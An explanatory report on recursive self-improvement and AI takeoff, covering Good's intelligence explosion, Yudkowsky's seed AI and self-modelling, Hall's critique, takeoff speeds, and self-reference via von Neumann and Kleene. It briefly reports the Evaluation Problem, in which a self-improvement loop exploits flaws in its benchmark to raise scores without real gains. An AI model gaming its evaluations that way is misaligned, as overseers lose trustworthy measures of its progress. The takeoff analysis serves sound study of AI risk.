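# Recursive self-improvement through self-modelling, and whether it could drive an AI takeoff

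## What the argument says and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement happens when a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. The idea is discussed mostly in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), where people have argued since the 1950s that a capable enough machine could take over the work of building better machines, and that progress might then outpace anything human engineers have managed. In a more specific version, an AI that can model its own algorithms could work out which changes would make it learn better, make them, and use its improved abilities to look for more. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this version from around 2000 and called an AI designed for this purpose a "seed AI".

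Much of the argument depends on the difference between performing better and learning better. A novice chess player may have to calculate at length to understand a position that an expert understands almost at once. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses this example to show how learning reduces the work a task requires. These two players differ in skill, but players can also differ in how well they learn. Imagine two novices of equal strength. One memorises twenty opening traps and starts winning. The other starts reviewing every lost game to find the move that lost it. The first may well have better results for a month, but the second has improved her learning ability, because she will now gain more skill from the same practice and time. This improvement becomes recursive only if her better way of studying also helps her find still better ways of studying.

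Sunehag makes a similar distinction between three tasks for a chess program: consulting a table of solved endgames during play, building that table, and improving the program that builds such tables. The third task reduces the work of improving the chess engine itself.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs on five premises.

1. A system can represent its own algorithms. It has a self-model, an internal description of how it works, good enough to predict what a change to itself would do.
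2. From that model, and from the record of its own performance, it can find changes that raise its learning ability.
3. It can tell the good changes from the bad ones.
4. The improved system finds more changes than the old one did, or larger ones.
5. The whole cycle runs faster than human research.

If all five hold for long enough, AI quickly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In this report, the improver is the part of a system or research process that proposes and selects changes, and the evaluator is the test, benchmark or proof used to decide whether to keep a change.

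Each premise can fail while the others hold, and the consequences depend on which one fails. A program may run well without a usable description of itself. It could still find improvements by trying changes blindly and keeping whatever works, so the loop can continue without a self-model, but there is one less reason to expect it to be quick or well aimed. A neuroscientist has the opposite problem, because she knows a great deal about how brains work but can do very little to change her own with that knowledge.

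The evaluator can also fail. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls this the Evaluation Problem. A self-improvement loop optimizes hard for the benchmark that guides it, and may eventually reach the maximum score or exploit flaws in the test. Nobody yet has a method for producing sound evaluations as fast as such a loop would use them up. The system could then keep adopting changes that raise its scores without improving anything of value.

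Good changes may also get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research labour to maintain the same rate of progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If a system makes itself 20% better at research but the next improvement is 30% harder to find, that improvement will take longer than the last one.

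The remaining premise is speed. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI model can take three months or more, so a system that needed a full training run for each new version could complete only about four cycles a year, however capable it was. But they also note that a company can use a software improvement in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Developers can also improve one model repeatedly after its main training, though it is unclear how much improvement this allows. If only the speed premise fails, the gains still compound, but slowly enough that people might be able to follow them.

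The second premise connects to the fourth only if the learning ability that the system gains is ability at the improver's own job. A system might come to learn protein structures from half the data and be no better at AI research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a change to one component need not improve a system's overall research ability.

### Good's argument and what it leaves open

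Discussions of the argument usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a paper by the British statistician Irving John Good that contains the version people remember. The idea is older than the paper. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and traces Good's own version back to 1959.

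Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

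The conclusion follows almost entirely from the definition. It is hard to dispute that a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at machine design. But the definition implies nothing about a machine that is only as good as a person, or about how any machine would go about the design. In his introduction, Good writes that people need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they can build the first ultraintelligent machine. Of the later machines, which other machines will design, he asks, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His argument does not involve a self-model. An ultraintelligent machine could design its successor on an entirely different plan, without studying its own workings.

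So Good offers a version of the fourth premise, does not rely on the first, and says little about the others. His word "unquestionably" is also too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that machines could design better machines without causing an explosion, if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the loop.

Good wrote only of "even better machines". *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later gave his thesis as the claim that an advanced machine intelligence could build "a smarter version of itself". Building a new version of oneself suggests having access to one's own design and knowing what to change in it, which is a further ability that Good never argued for.

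### Language models, weights and scaffolds

Good thought the first such machine would probably incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". Nobody has built one yet, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, and most of the evidence about self-improvement now comes from one kind of these networks.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It scores the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) based on the text so far, picks one, and repeats. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it scores tokens. Training sets the weights. A program first runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors, and later rounds adjust them again using worked examples, practice tasks and rewards. As Genewein and colleagues describe current practice, the weights are then frozen, so using the model does not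 change them.

A model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, made of ordinary program code, prompts and tools. The scaffold sends the model a question, runs any program the model writes, checks the result and retries if needed. It can also save notes and files, so information carries over between tasks even though the model's weights don't change.

This makes it less obvious what the "self" in self-improvement is. Sunehag observes that people who say a model knows something sometimes mean the weights alone and sometimes the whole arrangement, and that whether the claim is true can depend on which they mean. The same applies to claims that a model has improved itself. An agent that edits its scaffold is changing program text that a person could read. To change its weights, it has to run more training, which produces a new set of numbers that nobody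 wrote. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) counts scaffold edits as "recursive self-design" and does not require a system to rewrite its weights. An agent that scores higher only because somebody let it compute for longer has not improved itself, since its abilities are unchanged.

### Three things under one name

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three things: a program that rewrites itself, an AI that designs its successor, and a laboratory whose AI tools speed up its research. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

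The self-rewriting program is closest to the seed AI. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), such a program is recursive if a change it keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. An agent that edits the code it will use to make its next edit meets this criterion, but a program that follows a fixed procedure does not, even if its answers keep improving.

An AI can design its successor without altering itself, as an engineer builds a separate system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" in this sense. Its *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet".

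A month before that essay appeared, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term much more loosely. It quoted a research agenda in which Anthropic reported signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and described this as recursive self-improvement. By that definition, recursive self-improvement had already begun, although it had not happened by the definition in Anthropic's own essay. Cunningham and colleagues complain that the loosest definitions, which require only that a technology contribute to its own improvement, would include almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

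Genewein and colleagues try to cover the whole range with one definition. They define recursive self-improvement as AI helping with its own research and development, which produces better AI systems that can help further. In the narrowest sense, AI systems produce better code and designs for the next generation. But they also include improvement through data and through division of labour among many AI agents, and they think weak loops that still involve people are arguably running already. They use "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process refers back to itself, and intend no philosophical implication.

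Their data route shows how broad this definition is. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by training on games it had played against itself, while its underlying design stayed fixed. They offer culture, the long accumulation of textbooks and tools, as the human parallel. But a reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the argument about AI takeoff took place, classifies human progress as self-improvement that isn't recursive, because people still think with the brains their ancestors had fifty thousand years ago.

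Sunehag uses a stricter test, in which each successor must make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, and such gains must continue across successive systems. Neither a library nor a rewritten program automatically passes this test, which depends on how much work the next improvement takes. Sunehag adds that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, if enough workers and machines are added. A laboratory could therefore get faster every year without improving itself recursively in this sense.

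Because the term "recursive self-improvement" is muddled, Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid it and define four others. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not anyone lets it. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware. An intelligence explosion is growth to infinite capability in finite time. This last definition is a mathematical idealisation, and others use the term more loosely. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI compresses years of advances into months or less.

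None of the four guarantees the next. Self-sustaining acceleration matters most for the argument from self-modelling, because speeding up only while its owners keep buying computers would not show that an AI's gains come from its understanding of itself.

### Hard and soft takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, though LessWrong's entry on takeoff also includes takeoffs lasting minutes. The entry suggests that a takeoff might be soft because the learning algorithm could need more computing power than the hardware can provide, or because the AI could depend on feedback from the outside world, which arrives only as fast as events there happen.

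*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects other writers' definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If AI went from human level to vastly superhuman in eight months, the takeoff would be hard by the first definition and moderate by Bostrom's. By Christiano's, it would depend on how world output had grown in the years before.

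The speed of a takeoff is also a separate question from whether the growth happens in one AI or across the economy. The economist Robin Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's picture of a single AI that outstrips the rest of the world, but he thought machine intelligence could make the whole economy double in months. A hard takeoff also does not strictly need recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky had proposed it as the mechanism, but *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* records that he later suggested a hard takeoff could happen without it.

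## Yudkowsky's seed AI: a program that understands its own code

In November 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would greatly extend human life and intelligence, that he had invented the term "seed AI". He meant an AI that "understands its own source code" (the program text that programmers write) and can rewrite it. Rob Harris, another member, had thought the term was a flashy name for artificial life. In the exchange *Re: seed AI* (1999), he asked how anyone was going to make a program "understand", and what Yudkowsky meant by the word.

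Harris had picked the harder part of the definition. Any program with permission to edit its own file can rewrite itself, but nearly every possible edit would break it or achieve nothing. Understanding is supposed to let the program find the few edits that help. Yudkowsky answered only with a link to "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing", a section of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, the design document he had announced in 1998.

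Emlyn O'Regan had raised a different difficulty that July, asking what "better" means when an AI optimizes its code to get better at optimizing its code. O'Regan thought the standard had to come from outside the code, because the idea otherwise felt circular and empty. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that the task sounds circular only when described as a single task. Improving code takes many abilities, including causal analysis and combining designs, and the AI can do well or badly at each. He gave the example of Eurisko, an early self-modifying program whose rules of thumb worked on one another as well as on outside problems. This deals with the charge of emptiness, but Yudkowsky assumes that getting better at each ability makes the whole system better, which someone would still have to check.

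### What "understands" could mean

Yudkowsky (2002) gave a much fuller answer to Harris in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long paper published in 2007. Most of it describes the general intelligence that he thought a seed AI would need first. Part III is about what such an AI could do with access to its own code.

Shortly before Part III, Yudkowsky describes four degrees of binding between a model and the thing it represents. With a sensory binding, the model matches what the system observes. A predictive binding lets the system anticipate what it will observe next. A decisive binding lets it choose between actions by predicting their results, and a manipulative binding lets it work backward from a desired result to the actions that would produce it.

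He applies these degrees to self-knowledge through an imaginary AI called Aisa. Aisa can sense when it is using a particular heuristic, or rule of thumb. After many cases, it learns when it tends to use the heuristic and what usually results, so it can predict part of its own behaviour. It may also notice that one of its subprocesses produces useful thoughts in certain situations when given extra computing power. When Aisa starts giving the subprocess that power in those situations, it is using its self-model to change how it thinks.

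Aisa does all this without reading any source code. It learns about its own thinking by observing it. This kind of understanding is weaker than the 1999 definition requires, but easier to build.

Yudkowsky also asks what makes this a model of itself, when Aisa could model an identical AI in the same way. He answers that Aisa has control over itself, so it can decide which heuristic it will use, but it can only predict which one the other AI will use. If a plan has three steps and the first is useless without the other two, Aisa should take the first only if it expects its later self to finish the plan.

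### Why an AI might see itself better than people do

People can remember a birthday party, but not how their hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, encoded it. Yudkowsky lists other processes that are closed to human introspection: how the mind allocates attention, forms the core of a concept, moves from one thought to the next, or strengthens a skill through practice. People can study these processes from outside, but they can't notice them as they happen or deliberately adjust them.

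His explanation is that deliberate thought evolved recently, on top of older machinery that took shape when there was no deliberate thought for it to serve. Evolution also has great difficulty producing changes that help only in combination. For example, DNA has 64 three-letter codons but uses them for just 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a spare codon to a new amino acid would allow new proteins, but it would also alter every existing protein whose gene contains that codon, unless millions of other mutations happened at once to compensate. Programmers routinely make coordinated changes, so they could build a mind with access to its own workings from the start, on hardware that is already good at recording each step of a computation and copying its state exactly.

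The AI could also have a sense designed for code, which Yudkowsky calls a codic modality. He compares a human programmer, who lacks this sense, to a blind painter without even a visual cortex, and blames the lack for the fragility of software. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) uses the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A person reads it line by line and works out what each part does. Unless the program is very short, the person loses track and ends up reasoning about what the code is supposed to do. An AI with a codic modality would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, along with larger features such as repetition or modularity.

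One such feature might be a missing check for null pointers. A pointer tells a program where in memory to find something, and a null pointer points to nothing, so following one usually crashes the program. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to see a missing check as directly as a person sees an edge. One method he suggested was to simulate every line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, to build a statistical picture of what each line does. The modality would let the AI perceive code but would not write it. The AI would first learn to see code, then form concepts about what it saw, and only then imagine code that did not yet exist.

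He distinguished this from a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and from the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions, but as far as he knew it could not notice recurring patterns among them.

A later post, *Sensory modality for code*, tries to design this sense. It proposes grouping lines of code into boxes, labelling each box with what it does, then grouping the boxes in turn. Shortening a piece of code is straightforward, but a useful label has to separate what the code does from how it does it, and the post finds no general way to produce one. This is Harris's question again at a smaller scale, since a system that could write those labels would already understand the code.

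### Weak and strong self-improvement

To explain why self-modification would matter, Yudkowsky divides a self-improving process into an improver and a "content base", the material it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while the content grows. In human evolution, natural selection was the improver and genes were the content. Existing adaptations such as language made others possible, but natural selection itself did not improve. Similarly, in human culture, knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains acquiring it have stayed essentially the same.

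In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the content make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky says that full recursive self-improvement has no analogue in any known process, but he doesn't conclude that it must be explosive. Human brains were already powerful when culture began to accumulate, whereas a young seed AI would be a very weak improver. Its progress might therefore be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later, but we can't tell from the history of culture whether it would be.

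The boundary between weak and strong self-improvement is not obvious. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had distinguished brains that change only their high-level ways of learning from brains that could also alter or replace their neurons. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, classed the first kind as weak self-improvement, which he equated with learning. By this standard, the chess novice who starts reviewing her lost games has improved herself only weakly, even though she has become better at learning, because her brain still learns by the same low-level rules.

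Strong self-improvement works through what Yudkowsky calls self-encapsulation. Suppose programmers write the routine that searches an AI's memory, and the AI later rewrites it, so that the AI is now partly the cause of the routine. If the programmers then improve the AI's grasp of algorithms, it can improve the routine again, which gives the programmers better memory search without further work on memory.

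How much this adds depends on how much of itself the AI has already rewritten. If it has rewritten two small components out of a hundred, an upgrade to its intelligence lets it rework those two, but the programmers still have to improve the rest. A second round of improvements also doesn't guarantee a third. Yudkowsky expected the AI to need more intelligence to improve its deeper layers. Adding to its expertise would take the least, improving the mental skills behind that expertise would take more, and improving the underlying computations would take the most.

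### Four stages of understanding code

Yudkowsky sets out four stages in an AI's understanding of code. The stack in the second stage is his own example, and the other cases are illustrations.

1. The AI can change code without changing the algorithm, the step-by-step method that the code carries out. Optimizing compilers already did this. If a loop multiplies 60 by 60 on each of a million passes, a compiler can insert 3,600 and save a million multiplications. It doesn't need to know that an hour has 3,600 seconds.

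2. The AI can change algorithms to fit simple beliefs about what the code is for. A stack is a store from which a program always takes the newest item first, like a pile of plates. Programmers can build one from an array, which is a row of numbered slots, or from a linked list, in which each item records where to find the next. An AI at this stage would understand what the two have in common, and could replace the array with a linked list if the pile kept outgrowing its row. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought no AI could work this out on its own.

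3. The AI can connect simple measures of its thinking to particular algorithms. He suggests measuring how fast a concept comes to mind and how useful it then is. Suppose recall has slowed down as the AI has learned more. It might trace the delay to a routine that checks every stored concept in turn, write a replacement that uses an index, and time them both.

4. The AI has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system. It can follow a line from that concept, through what it observes of its own thinking, down to source code and stored data. Suppose it keeps solving puzzles from scratch even though they resemble puzzles it has solved before. It could reason that intelligence partly consists in spotting such resemblances, find the point in its thinking where a comparison would help, and write a process that makes one.

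An AI at the third or fourth stage can invent algorithms, but Yudkowsky warns that they may be no better than the ones it already has. It could diagnose its slow recall correctly and still write a slower replacement.

A second scale describes who does the improving. At the bottom, the AI contributes no more than an ordinary optimizing compiler. Then it learns to improve a few components, but so slightly that its work is useful mainly as a measure of progress. Later it may do a significant share of the programming, while people still supply nearly all the creative ideas. At the highest stage Yudkowsky lists, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time.

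An AI could write most of its own code and still be at the stage where people drive almost all the progress, if people supply the ideas. The share of its code that an AI writes is therefore not enough to tell which stage it has reached.

The list stops there because Yudkowsky knew that AI researchers treated discussion of later stages as taboo. He then names the missing stages anyway, in which the AI first equals its programmers' contribution and then exceeds it. People are closely involved for most of this sequence, which does not fit LessWrong's later definition of a seed AI as one that rewrites its code "without human intervention", perhaps starting from minimal intelligence. Yudkowsky expected programmers to dominate the early work and warned against relying on exponential growth from an unintelligent core.

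### The ladder question

An AI that understands its own code can still run out of improvements to make, so Yudkowsky treats the supply of improvements separately. An optimizing compiler has a fixed set of routines and is finished once it has applied them all. A program that searches through possible changes can find more improvements with more computing power, but each step of equal size takes many times more computing power than the last. A more capable AI might find more possible improvements than it has time to make, yet still need its programmers to make new kinds of improvement possible. At the most advanced stage, the AI's changes to itself sometimes make it smart enough to find improvements it previously could not.

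This leads to what he calls the ladder question, which is whether an AI that climbs one rung can see enough opportunities from there to reach the next. Suppose an AI finds and makes twenty improvements. The improved version finds twelve more, the version after that finds three, and the next finds none, so recursive self-improvement stops after three rounds. Whether this happens depends far more on how many further gains each one makes possible than on the size of any single gain. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how someone has arranged a row of dominoes.

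Yudkowsky writes that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, or how fast progress would be after that. He had been bolder a year earlier, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) called an "ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely scenario and also recommended planning for one because the stakes are so high.

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argues that self-improvement would continue past the human level. If people can build an AI with roughly human intelligence, it would be biological chauvinism to insist that this AI could never learn to improve its own source code, since people would already have solved that programming problem. The AI may not need to match people overall. Compilers had taken over most low-level optimization because they are fast and never get bored, and an AI with a codic modality might have similar advantages in higher-level design. He also thinks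 it would be too great a coincidence if every limit on AI took effect at exactly the level of *Homo sapiens*, which he regards as merely the first species clever enough to study the question.

The coincidence argument is reasonable evidence against a ceiling precisely at the human level. But the ceiling could just as easily be a little above that level as far above it, and the argument can't be used to estimate how quickly an AI would improve. More hardware could speed up the improvement. Yudkowsky notes that a project with impressive results might attract enough money to give its AI hundreds of times more computing power, but this growth would not be self-sustaining acceleration.

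Yudkowsky states most firmly that strong self-improvement needs a system that already has substantial general intelligence, so it is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". In the early stages, a weak AI would understand only small parts of itself and would need its programmers to supply clear measures of success. He allows that general intelligence might not be strictly necessary, since evolution produced intelligence without having any, but evolution took a very long time, and he considers general intelligence the better strategy.

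### Hall and the "bootstrap fallacy"

Many AI researchers had already seen a version of this promise fail. According to the computer scientist John Storrs Hall, they called the idea that a machine could learn and improve itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines whether it really is a fallacy. The paper doesn't cite Yudkowsky, but the idea it examines is much the same as his.

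The charge rested on half a century of experience. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, had listed self-improvement as a topic. But programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, while the more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Self-improving systems ran for a while and then stalled. Hall accepts that the charge is true of many machines, but asks whether it is true of all possible ones, or whether some level of ability, which he calls universality, would let a program improve itself without limit.

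Hall distinguishes universality, the ability to learn without a fixed limit, from the ability to build an equal. If people can make an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI could presumably make another at the same level, and so on for ever, without any of them being smarter than the first. This exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's argument from biological chauvinism. If people can improve an AI's code, a human-level AI probably can too, but it doesn't follow that its improvements would continue to accumulate. Hall also distinguishes universality from speed. A human-level AI that ran a thousand times faster could read a book in a second, but might still have a fixed limit on what it could learn.

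One argument against universality is that chimpanzees can learn but would never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they worked on it. A more theoretical objection concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to generalize from limited data. A system with strong assumptions learns quickly where they fit and badly elsewhere. Weaker assumptions make it more general but slower, perhaps too slow to be useful. If so, no practical learner could be fully general.

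On the other side, Hall observes that evolution also searches through possible designs, and that the search should get harder as organisms become more complex. By that reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he infers that some technique keeps the search manageable, and that programmers might be able to use it too.

Hall finds the argument from the scientific community most compelling. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans, and they get stuck in their assumptions, but others start from different assumptions, and eventually somebody finds a set that fits. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. If engineers can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them, so he concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible after all.

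That conclusion is more favorable to Yudkowsky than the phrase "bootstrap fallacy" suggests, but it weakens the case for a self-model. In Yudkowsky's terms, science is a weakly self-improving process, because scientists still have ordinary human brains. If Hall is right, a system can improve without limit even though no member of it can read or rewrite its own source code. Access to that code might make improvement faster, but unlimited improvement would not depend on it. Hall is also more confident than his evidence justifies, because a few centuries of scientific progress with no known upper limit cannot show that there isn't one.

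Hall expects a slower takeoff than others had imagined. He thinks unlimited feedback would require a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. People take about a decade to become experts, and early AI software would be incomplete and full of bugs. He also predicted the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Language models have made that ordering look wrong, since programming was one of the first skilled jobs they became good at, but his point about needing a community doesn't depend on it.

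### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about in 2006

In July 2006 Eric Baum, who had written a book on the nature of thought, objected that he could see no real difference between weak and strong self-improvement. He suggested that the top level of an intelligent system might be very simple, like an auctioneer who compares bids and picks the highest. That part could stay fixed while everything beneath it improved, and the system might become just as intelligent as one that rewrote its top level. He also denied that culture merely adds content to an unchanging mind, because people learned the axiomatic method and recursion from other people, and both changed how they think.

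Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, replied that it doesn't matter which level of an AI does the work or which level it improves, since the AI can direct its entire intelligence at itself. He defended the distinction mainly with a challenge: "Try thinking your neurons into running at 200MHz instead of 200Hz." No one had ever been able to do that through culture. He expected equally large gains from changing the brain's built-in software, reasoning that deeper access gives more power.

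The challenge shows that a mind with access to its lower levels has options that people lack. But the example concerns speed, which Hall rightly separates from the ability to learn without limit. Yudkowsky suggests that the built-in software could be improved just as much, but this is a guess. The challenge also doesn't refute Baum's point about culture. The chess novice who finds a better way to study has improved the process that will produce her next improvement, regardless of how her neurons work.

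They also disagreed about how hard the search is. Baum believed that writing the software for intelligence was NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves the problem efficiently as it gets larger. Yudkowsky agreed that this put perfect intelligence out of reach, but said that better approximations were achievable. He argued that hominid evolution had produced one improvement after another through small changes to what already existed. If the search were as hard as Baum thought, each equal step in intelligence should have taken exponentially more generations than the last, and the history of our ancestors did not show that pattern.

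This suggests that the rungs of the ladder are fairly close together on the stretch that evolution climbed, but it is weaker evidence about the stretch above. Yudkowsky conceded that evolution might have been working near the bottom of the range of possible designs, where large improvements are easy to find. He still expected an AI to go far beyond human intelligence before the search became too hard, but the evolutionary record can't confirm this because it stops at the human level.

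Since 2002 he had also stopped calling the growth of human culture exponential, only accelerating, and he was no longer sure that hominid evolution had accelerated at all on the way to whatever threshold it crossed. He withdrew some of the paper's vocabulary too, because saying that intelligence comes from "complexity", or that pieces of knowledge interact "synergetically", explained no more than calling it magic. Without those words, his account of weak self-improvement is that existing knowledge helps produce more knowledge, which leaves unexplained how this happens and how fast.

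The 2002 paper states that a seed AI "is" a strongly self-improving process. In 2006 Yudkowsky preferred to say that he thought people should be able to construct some minds of that kind. This revision was more substantial than he made it sound, because it turned part of a definition into a conjecture, which is a fairer description of what he had shown. He kept the underlying idea, and in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 post, he still described an AI that reaches a point where it can "strongly" improve itself.

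### The assumption that an AI's workings would be readable

The idea behind seed AI that has aged worst is that an AI's workings would be readable code. Each stage of understanding depends on it. An AI can recognize that an array and a linked list are both being used as stacks because a programmer wrote them for that purpose. In a language model, the program that runs the network is readable but fairly short. Nearly all of what the model can do is in the weights, and no programmer had a purpose in mind for any particular weight. A model could understand every line of its source code and still be unable to explain why it is good at chess and bad at long multiplication.

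Yudkowsky was right that a machine could have much better access to itself than a person does. No one can list the strengths of their own synapses, but a computer can print, copy or change every number in a neural network. He expected this access to lead to understanding, but for neural networks it mostly hasn't.

His own account of evolution suggests why. He thought human minds were hard to modify because evolution had built them through a vast number of small changes, each kept because it helped at the time, with nobody to reorganize the result. Training shapes a neural network in much the same way, and nothing requires the network to divide into parts with clear jobs. In this respect, a language model is more like an evolved brain than like the engineered mind Yudkowsky had in view.

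Yudkowsky had considered the possibility that an AI couldn't see into itself well enough to rewrite its own goals. In a table of assumptions for people trying to build safe AI, he lists such "self-opaque neural nets" among the convenient assumptions that designers shouldn't rely on. He says they should plan instead for an AI that understands its goal system and can alter it freely. This was sensible advice about a worst case but a poor guide to what the first capable systems would be like.

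The stages still apply fairly well to the scaffold around a language model, where an agent can find a slow search routine and replace it. For the model's weights, Aisa is a more promising example. It learned about itself by tracking which methods it used and how well they worked. This approach doesn't require readable code, but the system must correctly identify which methods it is using.

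## How a system can model itself, and how far language models do

The takeoff argument starts from a system that can represent its own algorithms, but there is an old reason to doubt that any system can do this fully. A perfectly detailed map of England, laid out in an English field, would have to include a smaller map showing itself. That map would have to include a still smaller one, and so on without end. A complete self-model seems to run into the same regress.

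The objection is correct about literal copies. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that any part of a finite text is shorter than the whole, so no program can contain its own full text as one of its parts. But a system can hold a description of the rest of itself, and then use that description a second time to fill in the part it leaves out, which is the description itself.

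### A machine that carries its own plans

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out this trick in the late 1940s. He was asking why machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves, when living things have offspring as complex as their parents. He imagined a machine floating among loose parts, with a tape of instructions and three units. A constructor builds whatever a tape describes, a copier duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and a controller determines when the other two act. The tape describes all three units but not itself.

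When the machine reproduces, its controller has the copier make two copies of the tape. The constructor follows one copy and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The machine uses the tape both as instructions and as an object to duplicate, so the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress.

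Von Neumann believed that machines need a certain minimum of "complication" to make others as capable as themselves or more so. By complication he meant how much a machine can do rather than how intricate it is. Machines below the minimum can make only simpler machines, while above it the process "can become explosive". Zhang and colleagues call this minimum the complexity threshold. Von Neumann was sure that it had to do with self-reproduction, but he couldn't say where it lies because he had no exact measure of complication. Copying alone takes a much simpler machine than his. In 1984 Christopher Langton made far simpler self-reproducing patterns on a computer by giving up the ability to build anything else.

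Von Neumann's machine can also evolve. Suppose it has a fourth unit that does some useful job, and the tape describes that unit too. A random error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller leaves the offspring sterile. But an error in the description of the fourth unit may only change how that unit does its job. Later generations inherit such changes, so selection can keep the useful ones. The machine carries a complete description of itself but never examines it, so von Neumann's explosion, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't require understanding.

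### A program that has its own source code

A program can use the same trick to print its own source code. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Here is a version in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the whole instruction again. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

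`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The text in quotation marks serves the same purpose as von Neumann's tape. Inside it, `%r` marks where Python should insert some text with quotation marks around it, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The final command inserts the quoted text into itself and prints the result, which is the line above.

The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a much more general result in 1938, known as the second recursion theorem. Take any computable procedure $Q$ that works on a program and an input. Then there is a program $p$ such that, for every input $y$,

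$$\varphi_p(y) \simeq Q(p, y).$$

Here $\varphi_p$ is the function that program $p$ computes, and $\simeq$ means that both sides give the same output or both run forever. In words, if a computer can calculate something from a program's source code, then some program can calculate it from its own source code. For a quine, $Q$ ignores the input and returns the program.

Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent form. Let $f$ be a procedure that turns any program into another program and always finishes. Then there is a program $e$ that behaves exactly like its own rewritten version:

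$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

The proof uses a program $d(u)$, defined for any program $u$, that runs $u$ on $u$'s own text and then runs the output as a program. Let $v$ be a program that computes $f(d(x))$ from $x$, and let $e$ be $d(v)$. When $e$ runs, it first runs $v$ on $v$'s own text, which produces $f(d(v))$. Since $d(v)$ is $e$, this output is $f(e)$, which $e$ then runs.

Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can produce a complete description of its own code without an infinite regress, but this provides little of what a takeoff would need. A quine, for example, prints its own source code but can do nothing else with it. Similarly, a person with a printout of their own genome has every letter but doesn't know which ones to change.

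The theorem doesn't make self-prediction fast, either. Suppose a simulator needs ten steps to reproduce one step of the program it simulates. A program then needs ten million steps to simulate a million steps of itself. If the simulated copy also begins by simulating itself, its million steps cover at most 100,000 steps of its own copy, so the original program's simulation contains little except the start of another self-simulation.

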